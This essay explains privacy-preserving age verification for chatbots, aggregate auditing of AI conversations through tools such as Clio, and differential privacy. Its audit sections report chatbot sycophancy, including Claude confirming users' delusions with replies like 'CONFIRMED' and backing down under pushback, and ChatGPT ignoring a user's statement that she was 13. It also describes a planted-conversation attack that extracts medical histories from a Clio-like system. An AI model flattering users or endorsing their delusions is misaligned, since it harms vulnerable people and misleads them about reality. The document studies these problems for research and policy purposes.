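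The French "double-blind" model is meant to prevent this. The data protection authority, CNIL, published a working demonstration in 2022, and in October 2024 the media regulator, Arcom, required pornography sites to offer at least one method of this kind. In CNIL's version, the site gives the user a random number, which the user takes to an organisation that knows their age, such as their bank. The organisation signs the number without being told which site it came from, and the user brings the signature back to the site. This is a *group signature*, which proves that an approved organisation signed but not which one, so the site doesn't learn which bank the user has.

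Neither the organisation nor the site can match the user to the visit alone, but they could if both kept the random number and compared their records. The user's anonymity therefore depends on the two not cooperating, and a court or a hacker could combine their records without their consent.

### Disclosing a single field

A wallet can also hold a whole identity document and disclose only part of it. The international standard for mobile driving licences does this with *digests*, short codes computed from longer data. For each field in the licence, the issuer computes:

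digest = hash(random number, field name, value)

A hash is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and its output is called a digest. The issuer hashes each field with a random number, signs the list of digests, and gives the wallet the fields and their random numbers. To prove a woman's age, her wallet sends the signed list, plus the field "over 18: true" and its random number. The site verifies the issuer's signature and then checks the digest of each field it received, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026) describes. The site receives only the digests of her name and date of birth, so both stay hidden.

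Without the random numbers, a site could hash every possible date of birth and see which one matched, because a century has only about 36,500 dates.

A user's privacy also depends on what information the site requests. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) gives the example of someone who proves their age by disclosing a signed date of birth, which reveals much more than that they are over 18.

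### How a signature can follow someone

Suppose a woman shows the same credential to a chatbot, a wine shop and a dating site. None of them sees her name, but all three receive the same signature and the same list of digests, which nobody else has. If they compare records, they can tell that the same person visited all three, and the other two can learn her delivery address from the wine shop. This is called *linkability*, and it means that a credential can be used to track a person even if it hides her name.

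One remedy is to use each credential only once. The issuer signs a batch of, say, thirty, each with new digests and a new signature, and the wallet discards each one after use. The sites then have no repeated digests or signatures to match. But the issuer produced all thirty signatures and could have kept a list of them. If the dating site's records leaked, the issuer could look up who had received the credential with a given signature.

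A *zero-knowledge proof* closes this gap, because it convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. A small example, which the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published in 1989, shows how that is possible. A wallet has a secret number x, and the site knows y = gˣ, where g is a fixed public number. (The results are remainders after division by a huge prime, so nobody can work back from y to x in practice.) The wallet proves that it knows x as follows:

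1. The wallet picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ.
2. The site replies with a random number c.
3. The wallet sends s = r + c × x.
4. The site checks that gˢ = t × yᶜ.

The check succeeds because both sides equal g to the power r + cx. Someone who didn't know x could prepare a t that worked for one value of c, but would have to guess which value the site would choose. The site learns nothing about x because r disguises it. Anyone could fake a record of the exchange by choosing c and s first and then calculating a t to fit, so the record can't contain any information about x.

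In this example the site still receives y, which could serve as a tracking number. Google's system hides much more. The wallet proves that it holds a document validly signed by a recognised issuer, that the document's "over 18" field is true, and that the document belongs to this phone. The site never receives the document or the signature, so it has nothing that the issuer could recognise.

Earlier schemes with the same properties required issuers to adopt new kinds of signature. In 2024, Matteo Frigo and Abhi Shelat at Google showed how to build such proofs from the signatures that mobile identity documents already carry, so issuers don't have to change anything. A phone took about 1.2 seconds to produce a proof. Google released the code in July 2025. *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance* (Stapelberg, 2025) connects the release with Google's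 work on European age checks with Sparkasse, a group of German savings banks.

| Design | What the site receives | Who could trace the visit to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Third party checks a document | Yes or no | The third party alone |
| Double-blind check | A signature on a random number | The issuer and the site together |
| Single field, reused credential | "Over 18" and the same signature every time | The issuer and the site together, or several sites together |
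| Single field, single-use credential | "Over 18" and a new signature | The issuer and the site together |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof of "over 18" | Nobody, from the proof alone |

The protection in the last row is limited, because a site can still recognise people by their login or internet address. Chatbot users are usually logged in, so a zero-knowledge proof mainly helps keep their chatbot account from being linked to the rest of their lives.

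### The EU's app

The European Commission presented a free, open-source age verification app in April 2026. Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) explains that users prove their age once to an issuer that their country has approved, such as a bank or post office. The app then gives a site a yes or no. Each proof works only once, the issuer isn't told where it was used, and there is no central EU database of ages.

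According to the European Commission's *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026), countries can offer the app by itself or build it into their digital identity wallets. Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain are piloting it, and the Commission wants it to be available throughout the EU by the end of 2026.

How private the finished app is will depend on choices that countries are still making. The Commission's Recommendation of 29 April says that a site should by default receive only "true" or "false", and that safeguards against tracking should include zero-knowledge proofs. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission’s Approach to Age Verification* points out that the Recommendation isn't binding, gives little technical detail and came only weeks after security flaws were found in the app. A technical annex on zero-knowledge proofs followed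 in July, according to the references in *Clear Human Web* (2026). If a country offers only single-use proofs, sites can't track people across the web, but an issuer and a site that pooled their records might still identify someone.

### California's age signal

California's design has no issuer and uses hardly any cryptography. Under AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, whoever sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age or date of birth. The operating system then tells apps which of four bands the user belongs to: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law as signed in October 2025 takes effect on 1 January 2027, with six more months for devices set up before then.

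Lawmakers have since changed the law. In July 2026, they removed provisions from the amending bill, AB 1856, that would have widened it (Alajaji, *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, 2026). The Assembly gave the bill its final approval in August by 69 votes to 0 (California Legislature, *California AB1856*, 2026). Lawmakers also voted to exempt software under common open-source licences, according to Tom's Hardware (*California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law*).

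Apple or Google receives the user's age and tells the app only the age band. Nobody has to show a document, but nobody checks the age, so the signal is a declaration. It should be more reliable than a birth date typed into a chatbot, because a parent who sets up a child's phone has little reason to lie. A teenager who sets up her own phone can enter any age, and the signal may also be wrong on a shared tablet or absent when she opens the chatbot's website in a browser.

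With this signal alone, a chatbot could respond correctly to the 13-year-old who asks for a strict diet and never mentions her age. It would read her age band when the app opened, apply the rules for that band and delete the signal when the app closed. The company wouldn't have to predict her age from her behaviour. An evaluator could test the system by sending the same request with each of the four signals.

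Under AB 1043, a developer that receives the signal is treated as knowing the user's age band, but it must rely on its own information instead if that information is clear and convincing. This arguably applies when a user on an "adult" phone writes repeatedly that she is 13, a statement ChatGPT ignored in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. A single mention might not be enough, because it could come from a story.

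The signal poses a privacy risk that a proof of adulthood doesn't, because it directly reveals that a user is under 13 to apps, including those whose makers want to exploit children. The law restricts what developers may do with the age band, but dishonest developers will still receive it.

### What the law makes companies collect

Few laws on chatbots and children specify a single method of checking age, and the method used largely determines how much data a company collects.

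In the EU, Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors but doesn't require them to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. The article doesn't clearly apply to every chatbot. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, would cover chatbots explicitly. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the Act's protections would apply to every user unless the company had established that the user was over 18.

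A company could therefore comply without checking anyone's age by giving all users the protected version, but most companies probably won't. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends*, Roeingh (2026) notes that a chatbot couldn't by default reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Since adults whose age hadn't been checked would count as minors, those who wanted their chatbot to remember past conversations might have to prove their age.

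A proof of "over 18" also wouldn't be enough for the youngest users. Under the EU Kids Act, children under 13 could use chatbots only through tools that their parents control, according to Galissaire (2026) in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*. The rule addresses a real need, since 16% of the French 11- and 12-year-olds in a survey she describes regularly use AI companions. But parental control requires a link between a child's account and a parent's, which reveals more than an age band does. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, told Reuters that storing such links on this scale would attract criminals (quoted by LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*). The group is right about this risk, though its members would prefer not to have the law.

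The UK's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks for pornography, including pornography generated by a chatbot. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts methods ranging from face scans to confirmation by a bank, so a company can comply using a method that collects a lot of data. The data protection regulator has acted against platforms that failed to check ages properly, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, so collecting too little data can also be a privacy offence.

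Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required companion chatbots to check ages before providing sexual or self-harm material, but they also let the company choose the method. Australia took the same approach to its ban on social media for under-16s. Reuters reports that in one trial, 50 test accounts gave their age as 16 and no platform asked any of them for proof. Without a prescribed method, companies may collect passports or not ask for any proof.

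The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill from October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify ages with government identity documents or another "commercially reasonable" method (Chambers' *The GUARD Act*). That wording permits a zero-knowledge proof but gives companies no reason to prefer one. A California bill, SB 1119, would let chatbots rely on AB 1043's age signal instead. The bill would also make them delete conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to a longer memory (Persona, 2026). That would protect children's privacy, but a monitor would lose any warning signs more than two days old.

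### Who is left out

Some adults lack a passport, a bank account or a suitable phone. A contributor to the EU app's public code repository objected in *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration* that the planned security checks would make the app depend on Google and Apple, shutting out people who avoid both companies' software. Adults without a credential can usually use a selfie or an uploaded document instead, so people with few identity documents or old phones may get the least privacy.

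Everyone else has to trust the issuers. A careless or corrupt issuer could certify children as adults, and this would be harder to discover because nobody can trace a suspicious proof to a person. The Commission plans to publish a list of providers that meet its standards, which should help. Even if the issuer is honest, a proof doesn't show that the credential's owner is the person typing.

Another worry is that proofs will work so well that every site requires one. Companies now have some reason not to demand passports, because doing so loses them customers and leaves them with data to guard. A free proof that takes a second removes both reasons. About half of US states already have an age verification law for the internet, according to Barnett (2026) in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets*. Schmon (2026), in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and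 Trustworthy*, expects the KIDS Act to put many more services behind age checks. Both write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that generally opposes such laws, but official bodies share some of the concern. In November, the EU's data protection supervisor called the Commission's planned checks unnecessary and immature, Meineck (2026) reports in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen*. France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s partly because the legislature hadn't provided privacy safeguards for the age checks the ban would require (Inside Privacy).

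Cryptography can't answer this objection, because the objection is about how often people have to prove something, not what the proof reveals. For chatbots, the best answer is to ask for proof only when a user asks for something that is dangerous for children, such as a strict diet.

The last difficulty is that a missing proof also hints at a user's age. Take a million accounts again, 100,000 of them held by minors. If 80% of the adults prove their age, the accounts without proof belong to 180,000 adults and 100,000 minors, so minors hold 36% of them. If 98% of the adults do, only 18,000 adults are left without proof and the minors' share rises to 85%. As more adults prove their age, a missing proof becomes stronger evidence that the user is a minor, even though no minor has disclosed anything. A company can limit the damage by never showing advertisers or other users who has proved their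 age. It will still have the list itself unless it asks for a new proof each time one is needed and stores none of the results.

### No certificate for a crisis

Extending these systems to health would be technically easy. A psychiatrist could sign a credential recording a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and a wallet could prove the diagnosis to a chatbot without revealing the patient's name. No comparable system exists, and nobody should build one.

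A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement it proves. "Over 18" is true of most people and embarrasses nobody, so a leak would do little harm. "At risk of suicide" is what the user needs to keep private, and the proof doesn't protect that fact once the chatbot company attaches it to an account. Requiring proof of risk would also miss many of the people in danger, such as a newly widowed woman who has no diagnosis to certify or a man in mania who wouldn't present his.

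Having healthy users prove that they are well instead would be worse. An adult can prove once that they are over 18, because that stays true, but a certificate that someone isn't suicidal could be out of date within hours. Anyone who failed to produce one would also look ill.

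## Auditing conversations in aggregate

A company can find out whether its chatbot harms people in crisis without identifying users or asking anyone to certify that they are in crisis. It can use *aggregate auditing*, which means studying patterns across many conversations and reporting only on groups of them. If an audit showed that the chatbot endorses delusions in one conversation in a thousand, the company could retrain it to protect future users.

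### How Clio works

The best documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a process with five main steps. Suppose a woman in Leeds tells Claude that her husband Martin died last week and asks for help with his eulogy.

1. *Extraction.* A small model reads each conversation in a random sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants, which language they use and how concerning the conversation is on a scale of 1 to 5. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so the widow's conversation becomes "The user asked for help writing a eulogy for a spouse."
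2. *Clustering.* Software converts each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers. The method, called k-means, places a chosen number of centres, assigns every answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.
3. *Minimum group sizes.* Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
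4. *Description.* A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster, along with some from just outside it for contrast, and writes a short name and a two-sentence summary. Its instructions also forbid private details.
5. *Privacy check.* Another model grades each summary from 1 (identifies a person or a few people) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes the clusters that fail. A summary that narrows the search to a few thousand people gets a 3, which is a pass.

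An analyst can then see that, say, 900 conversations were about eulogies without seeing the conversations themselves. The team estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

### What the tests covered

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on another set about 18 harmful topics, such as dangerous home medical procedures. The team thinks the drop was partly due to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the invented conversations worse.

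The 84% matters more for finding harm to vulnerable users, but neither figure covers the judgements that such a search depends on. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the original tests measured how well Clio identifies topics, not how well it judges the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. Claude also tends to find a problem when asked to look for one, and its summaries can overstate simple agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is by sorting conversations into fixed categories, and using the cluster summaries only to understand what each category contains.

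In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries. The auditor was a language model, though it had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. A bigger limitation is the small number of cluster summaries. There would be only 50 if each cluster contained 100 conversations, the figure Tamkin and colleagues use to estimate costs. Finding no leaks in 50 summaries is compatible with a true leak rate of nearly 6%.

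### Leaks

A summary of conversations can expose someone by quoting them. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this by planting fake email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases in 3,000 invented conversations, which software sorted into 54 clusters. When the summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters whose conversations contained any.

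Mehta then withheld every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern-matching rules to delete identifying strings from the remaining summaries. These steps removed every planted string, but also 22 of the 54 clusters. The result is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems, because the rules included patterns for "canary-like" strings, meaning strings like the planted ones. Real users can be identified without a phone number or an email address, for instance if a user mentions that she is the only vet in her village and that her husband drowned in June.

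The 22 missing clusters held only 136 of the 1,835 planted strings. If Mehta's software spread the strings evenly across conversations, those clusters contained about 7% of the conversations. A minimum cluster size can therefore hide two fifths of the topics while excluding few conversations, which makes it a poor choice for anyone looking for unusual harms.

Minimum sizes don't always hide small groups, either. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company withholds the figure for high frustration, a reader can work out that one user was highly frustrated. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

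Clio's summaries don't simply copy users' text, so CanaryBench doesn't measure how often Clio leaks. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) tested Clio more directly by attacking a copy of it on their own computers. Their targets were invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from the WildChat collection. An attacker who planted conversations and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and was almost never wrong. The automated privacy check missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer conversations when the collection was larger, but remained just as precise.

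Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, because the attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling conversations, and the planted ones would have to survive random selection and human review. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from summaries it was about to publish. The team couldn't identify any, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit left out attackers who plant conversations. Their result is compatible with the audit's, since the Imperial team worked only from data meant for publication. Neither result provides a formal guarantee limiting what any attacker could learn.

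### Disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Clio to look for harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows this directly, so the team mainly measured a conversation's *potential* to lead to disempowerment.

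A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each kind of potential, and for four factors that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. It rated vulnerability on this scale:

| Level | Signs in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The user is stable, with good judgement and adequate support |
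| Mild | The user is under some stress but coping |
| Moderate | Acute distress, a major upheaval or impaired decision-making |
| Severe | An acute crisis or imminent danger |

The scale describes the user's present state rather than a diagnosis, so it suits vulnerability that comes and goes. The newly widowed woman would probably count as moderate, but the man in mania might count as "none" because he shows no distress.

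The model flagged severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, or roughly 5,000 in the sample. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, as when Claude confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Sycophancy was the most common mechanism. In some conversations, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" in reply to users who believed they were prophets or victims of a conspiracy. Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as regret at sending a message Claude drafted, appeared in 0.018%.

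These figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass it on every conversation that people hadn't rated severe. The screening step also missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

Conversations with more vulnerable users had more potential for disempowerment. We would expect this if chatbots harm vulnerable people most, but the same model judged both vulnerability and disempowerment potential from the same transcript. Signs of despair in the user's messages may have made it judge Claude's replies more harshly, much as Kempermann's judge was stricter about advice to vulnerable readers.

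Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average, so training a chatbot on such ratings could make the problem worse. These conversations also became more common during 2025, but the totals don't show why. Users might have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a larger number of vulnerable people might have started rating their conversations.

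### Sycophancy by subject

Aggregate findings can lead to fixes. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier identified about 38,000 of these (6%) in which users asked what they should do in their own lives. Another automated grader judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, for instance by giving undeserved praise or backing down when challenged.

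Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%), and users pushed back more in conversations about relationships than elsewhere. Anthropic invented relationship conversations that imitated this pushback and trained its next models on them.

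In a test that continued real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because other things also changed between the models. It found and worked on this weakness without needing to know which users Claude had flattered.

Anthropic focused on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. That is sensible for helping many people, but it favours common harms over severe ones. Telling a man in mania that he is a prophet may harm him more than telling him that his girlfriend is in the wrong, but the prophet conversation would probably fall under spirituality rather than relationships. Fortunately, the new models were less sycophantic in other subjects too.

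### A few heavy users

An earlier study, published by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in March 2025, used software to look for emotional cues in more than three million ChatGPT conversations without any human reading them. OpenAI also surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare overall, but a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues, a pattern that reviewing each conversation separately would miss. In a parallel trial, nearly 1,000 volunteers used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it most tended to report more loneliness and dependence. The heavy use may not have caused the loneliness, because the volunteers chose how long to use the chatbot.

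The software has to group conversations by user, at least temporarily, to discover that a few people account for much of the emotional use. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately because of privacy restrictions, so they can't tell whether their 5,000 or so severe conversations came from 5,000 people or from a few hundred who kept coming back. The second possibility would raise more concern about dependence.

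### Is removing the name enough?

Software that labels a user "severely vulnerable" is making an inference about a person, even if the company keeps only a count of those labels. Under the GDPR, the labelling probably counts as profiling if the software can still link the conversation to an account when it assigns the label. European law is more lenient about statistics than about decisions concerning individuals. Article 9 has an exception for research and statistics, but only with a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned.

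Unlinking the label from the user protects them from most of the dangers of a health file. Nobody can use a percentage to blackmail a particular user or send the police to them. A false label also does the user little harm if it only makes a total slightly wrong.

The weakness is that the company chooses whether to unlink the label. Anthropic also runs a version of Clio to enforce its rules, without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says the results "can be linked back to individual accounts", though only a small number of authorised staff may see them. Tamkin and colleagues describe using this version against spammers and people who resold access to Claude, not to find people in distress. But only Anthropic's policies and access controls prevent it from putting the vulnerability questions into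 this version, which could produce a list of accounts whose owners seem to be in crisis.

A company can also use aggregate data to exploit people it can't name. A careful company would treat the finding that users like disempowering conversations as a warning, but one that wants people to stay online longer could use it as a reason to encourage those conversations. Removing names doesn't address this, because the company can change how its chatbot treats everyone.

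Unlinking is probably enough to justify research like Anthropic's if the company deletes the individual labels once it has the totals and lets an outsider confirm the deletion. These steps won't satisfy people who object to software assessing their state of mind at all. A company could let them opt out, but if people in a crisis opted out more often than others, the totals would understate the problem.

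### What totals leave out

An aggregate audit can't help the people whose conversations it counts. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations in mid-December and published their results in January, by which time many of the crises would have passed or ended badly. Even an immediate count would not have let anyone reach those users. A company that wants to help someone during a crisis still needs a classifier that reacts within the conversation, such as the one that triggers Anthropic's helpline banner.

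Small groups disappear too. The smallest share of conversations that an audit can report is:

smallest visible share = minimum group size ÷ sample size

Suppose an audit reports only groups of at least 50 conversations. (Anthropic doesn't publish its own minimum.) In a sample of 100,000, it would miss any group that makes up less than one conversation in 2,000. If signs of psychosis or mania were as rare in conversations as in OpenAI's count of ChatGPT messages (0.01%), the sample would contain about ten such conversations, too few to report. A sample of a million would contain about 100, enough to report, but the group would fall below the minimum again if an analyst narrowed it to users who wrote in Portuguese.

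Clustering can hide a group of users even when the group is large enough to form its own cluster. Clio usually groups conversations by what the user wants, so a man in a manic episode who asks for help with a new company may be grouped with ordinary founders. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

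Transcripts also show little about what happened after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues could detect actual harm only when the user revealed it in the same conversation, and most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it. Someone who leaves a job or a marriage on Claude's advice may never come back to mention it.

### Who can check the totals

Outsiders mostly have to take the figures in AI companies' usage reports on trust. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real conversations and aims to fill this gap.

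In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its data. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each received results from about 250,000 conversations. The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. Its early results suggest that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and that users pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed. The researchers can't tell from this whether Claude's warmth improved people's moods or Claude was warmer with cheerful people.

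Anthropic could review the three groups' work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but couldn't stop them from publishing unwelcome findings. However, the groups never saw any conversations. Anthropic ran the software and had the final say over which clusters to share. It altered or removed less than 5% of the clusters in each study, mostly to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards.

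The researchers also had trouble checking their questions. They practised on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected the wording had caused the software to make errors. An outsider who can't read any conversations has little chance of discovering such an error without the company's help.

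Researchers can get conversations from users who donate them, instead of from the company. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses chat histories that 300 people obtained from OpenAI under the GDPR's right of access. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of how companion chatbots respond in vulnerable conversations, started with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI. The researchers kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

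Donated conversations let outsiders read what the chatbot wrote, a big advantage over Clio's summaries. But people choose what to donate, so the samples can't show how common a problem is. Donors also give up much more privacy than the users Clio counts. *Bowling with ChatGPT* didn't collect the file with users' profile information, but it warns that the conversations themselves could still identify a donor.

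It might be better for independent auditors to work inside the company's systems. They could apply their own questions to a random sample of conversations, read a small number of them with the users' permission to check the answers, and take away only the totals. The public would then have to trust the auditors, but would no longer have to rely on the company alone.

### California's count

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year the total number of these referrals they made in the previous calendar year, according to the California Legislature's *CA SB243*. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and must describe how the company detects and responds to suicidal thoughts.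 They may not include identifiers, a California Assembly summary notes, and the office must post data from them on its website, according to Health Law Advisor.

This is very good for privacy, since the state learns nothing about any user, but it also learns little about safety. Suppose two companies each have a million users, of whom 1,500 are suicidal, and each sends one referral to every user it flags. The first uses the classifier from the earlier example, which catches 90% of the suicidal users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The second company's classifier catches only 30% of the suicidal users and wrongly flags 1.1% of the others.

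| | Correct referrals | Mistaken referrals | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Second company | 450 | 10,984 | 11,434 |

The second company misses 70% of the people in danger but reports slightly more referrals than the first. A rise in referrals from one year to the next would be just as hard to interpret, because it could reflect more users, more crises or a lower threshold for referral.

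A California Legislature analysis describes another version of the bill, which would also have required companies to count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide and to submit to regular audits by an independent third party. The count would have measured the chatbot's behaviour rather than users' distress, and an auditor could have measured how many crises the classifier missed. The state could still learn a good deal about missed crises, without data about any real user, by asking every company to run its classifier on the same set of invented conversations and publish its recall, the share of crises it detected.

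## Differential privacy and rare harms

A shared set of invented conversations would show which crises a classifier misses, but not how often real users come to harm. Someone has to publish totals about real conversations to show that, and even a total can expose a person. Suppose a company reports that 20 users in a small town had conversations flagged for suicide. A woman there deletes her account, and the company corrects the figure to 19. A neighbour who knows she left can work out that she was one of the 20.

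Even if a report contains no names and every group has at least ten people, a neighbour may be able to link a fall in a total to one user. *Differential privacy* sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any published result. It does this by adding random noise to each total, so the neighbour couldn't tell whether the figure fell because of her or because of the noise.

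### The definition

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be a procedure that publishes something about a dataset with some randomness mixed in. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

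ε is the *privacy budget*. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, and it is zero in the examples below unless stated otherwise.

At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so no result can become more than 2.72 times as likely because of one record. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) calls this factor the "risk multiplier". Suppose a woman fears that an insurer will read an audit of chatbot conversations and refuse to cover her. If the chance of that is 2% when the audit uses a harmless conversation in place of hers, it is at most about 5.4% when the audit uses hers. This holds whatever else the insurer knows about her.

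Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning about groups. If an audit finds that people who write to a chatbot at 4 a.m. are often in crisis, an insurer can apply that finding to a user who writes at that hour, even if the audit never included her. Kohli and Blumenstock (2024), in *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy*, explain that the definition of differential privacy deliberately doesn't treat such inferences as privacy violations.

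### Counting 20 harmful conversations

Suppose an audit finds 20 harmful conversations and the company wants to publish the number at ε = 1. Replacing one conversation can change the count by at most 1. The usual method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero:

probability density of noise x = (1 ÷ 2b) × e^(−|x| ÷ b), where b = largest possible change ÷ ε

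Here b is 1. If the true count were 19 instead of 20, the distance between any possible published figure and the true count would change by at most 1, so that figure's probability would change by a factor of at most e, as the definition requires.

The typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is √2 × b, or about 1.4. The published figure will be between 17 and 23 about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose.

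But this protects only one conversation, and a person in trouble may have many. To protect everything a person wrote, the company has to add enough noise to hide a change in all of that person's conversations at once. It first limits how many conversations each person can contribute, because without a limit no amount of noise would be enough. If the limit is 50, one person could change the count by 50, so b is 50 and the typical noise is about 71, which hides the 20. The published figure would be below zero about a third of the time.

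The company can avoid most of this noise by counting people instead of conversations. One person can change the number of users who had at least one harmful conversation by only 1, so the noise falls back to 1.4. But the software must then group conversations by user before counting, and the result no longer distinguishes a user who had one harmful conversation from one who had them for months. If all 20 conversations came from one man, the true count would be 1.

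A lower limit on each person's contributions also reduces noise, but it discards data from the heaviest users. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that chooses such limits automatically, aiming for the 83rd percentile of what people contribute. That is sensible for most statistics, but it could be a serious flaw in an audit of emotional dependence, because a few heavy users account for much of the emotional use of chatbots.

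### Every question uses up some privacy

Two noisy answers about the same data reveal more than one answer does, because the noise in them partly cancels out. Anyone who asked the same question a thousand times could average the answers and recover the true count almost exactly. The budgets of separate analyses therefore add up. Two analyses at ε = 1 have a combined budget of 2, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 7.4. Ten such analyses have a budget of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000.

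This simple sum is often pessimistic. Kairouz and colleagues also discuss a less wasteful way to add budgets, which is available to anyone who accepts a small δ:

total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k × ln(1 ÷ δ))

For k = 100 questions at ε = 0.1 each and a δ of one in a million, the formula gives a total ε of 6.3, rather than the 10 from adding the individual values. They themselves worked out exactly how much privacy is left after k questions, which is somewhat more than the formula suggests.

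Privacy loss from weekly counts accumulates for people but not for individual conversations. A conversation from the first week of March appears only in that week's count, so later counts don't use up any more of its privacy budget. But a woman who talks to a chatbot every week appears in all 52 counts in a year, and if each is published at ε = 1, her total is ε = 52. To keep her total at 1, the company would have to publish each count at ε = 1/52. The typical noise in each count would then be about 74, even if the company counted each person only once a week.

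### Randomising the answer on the phone

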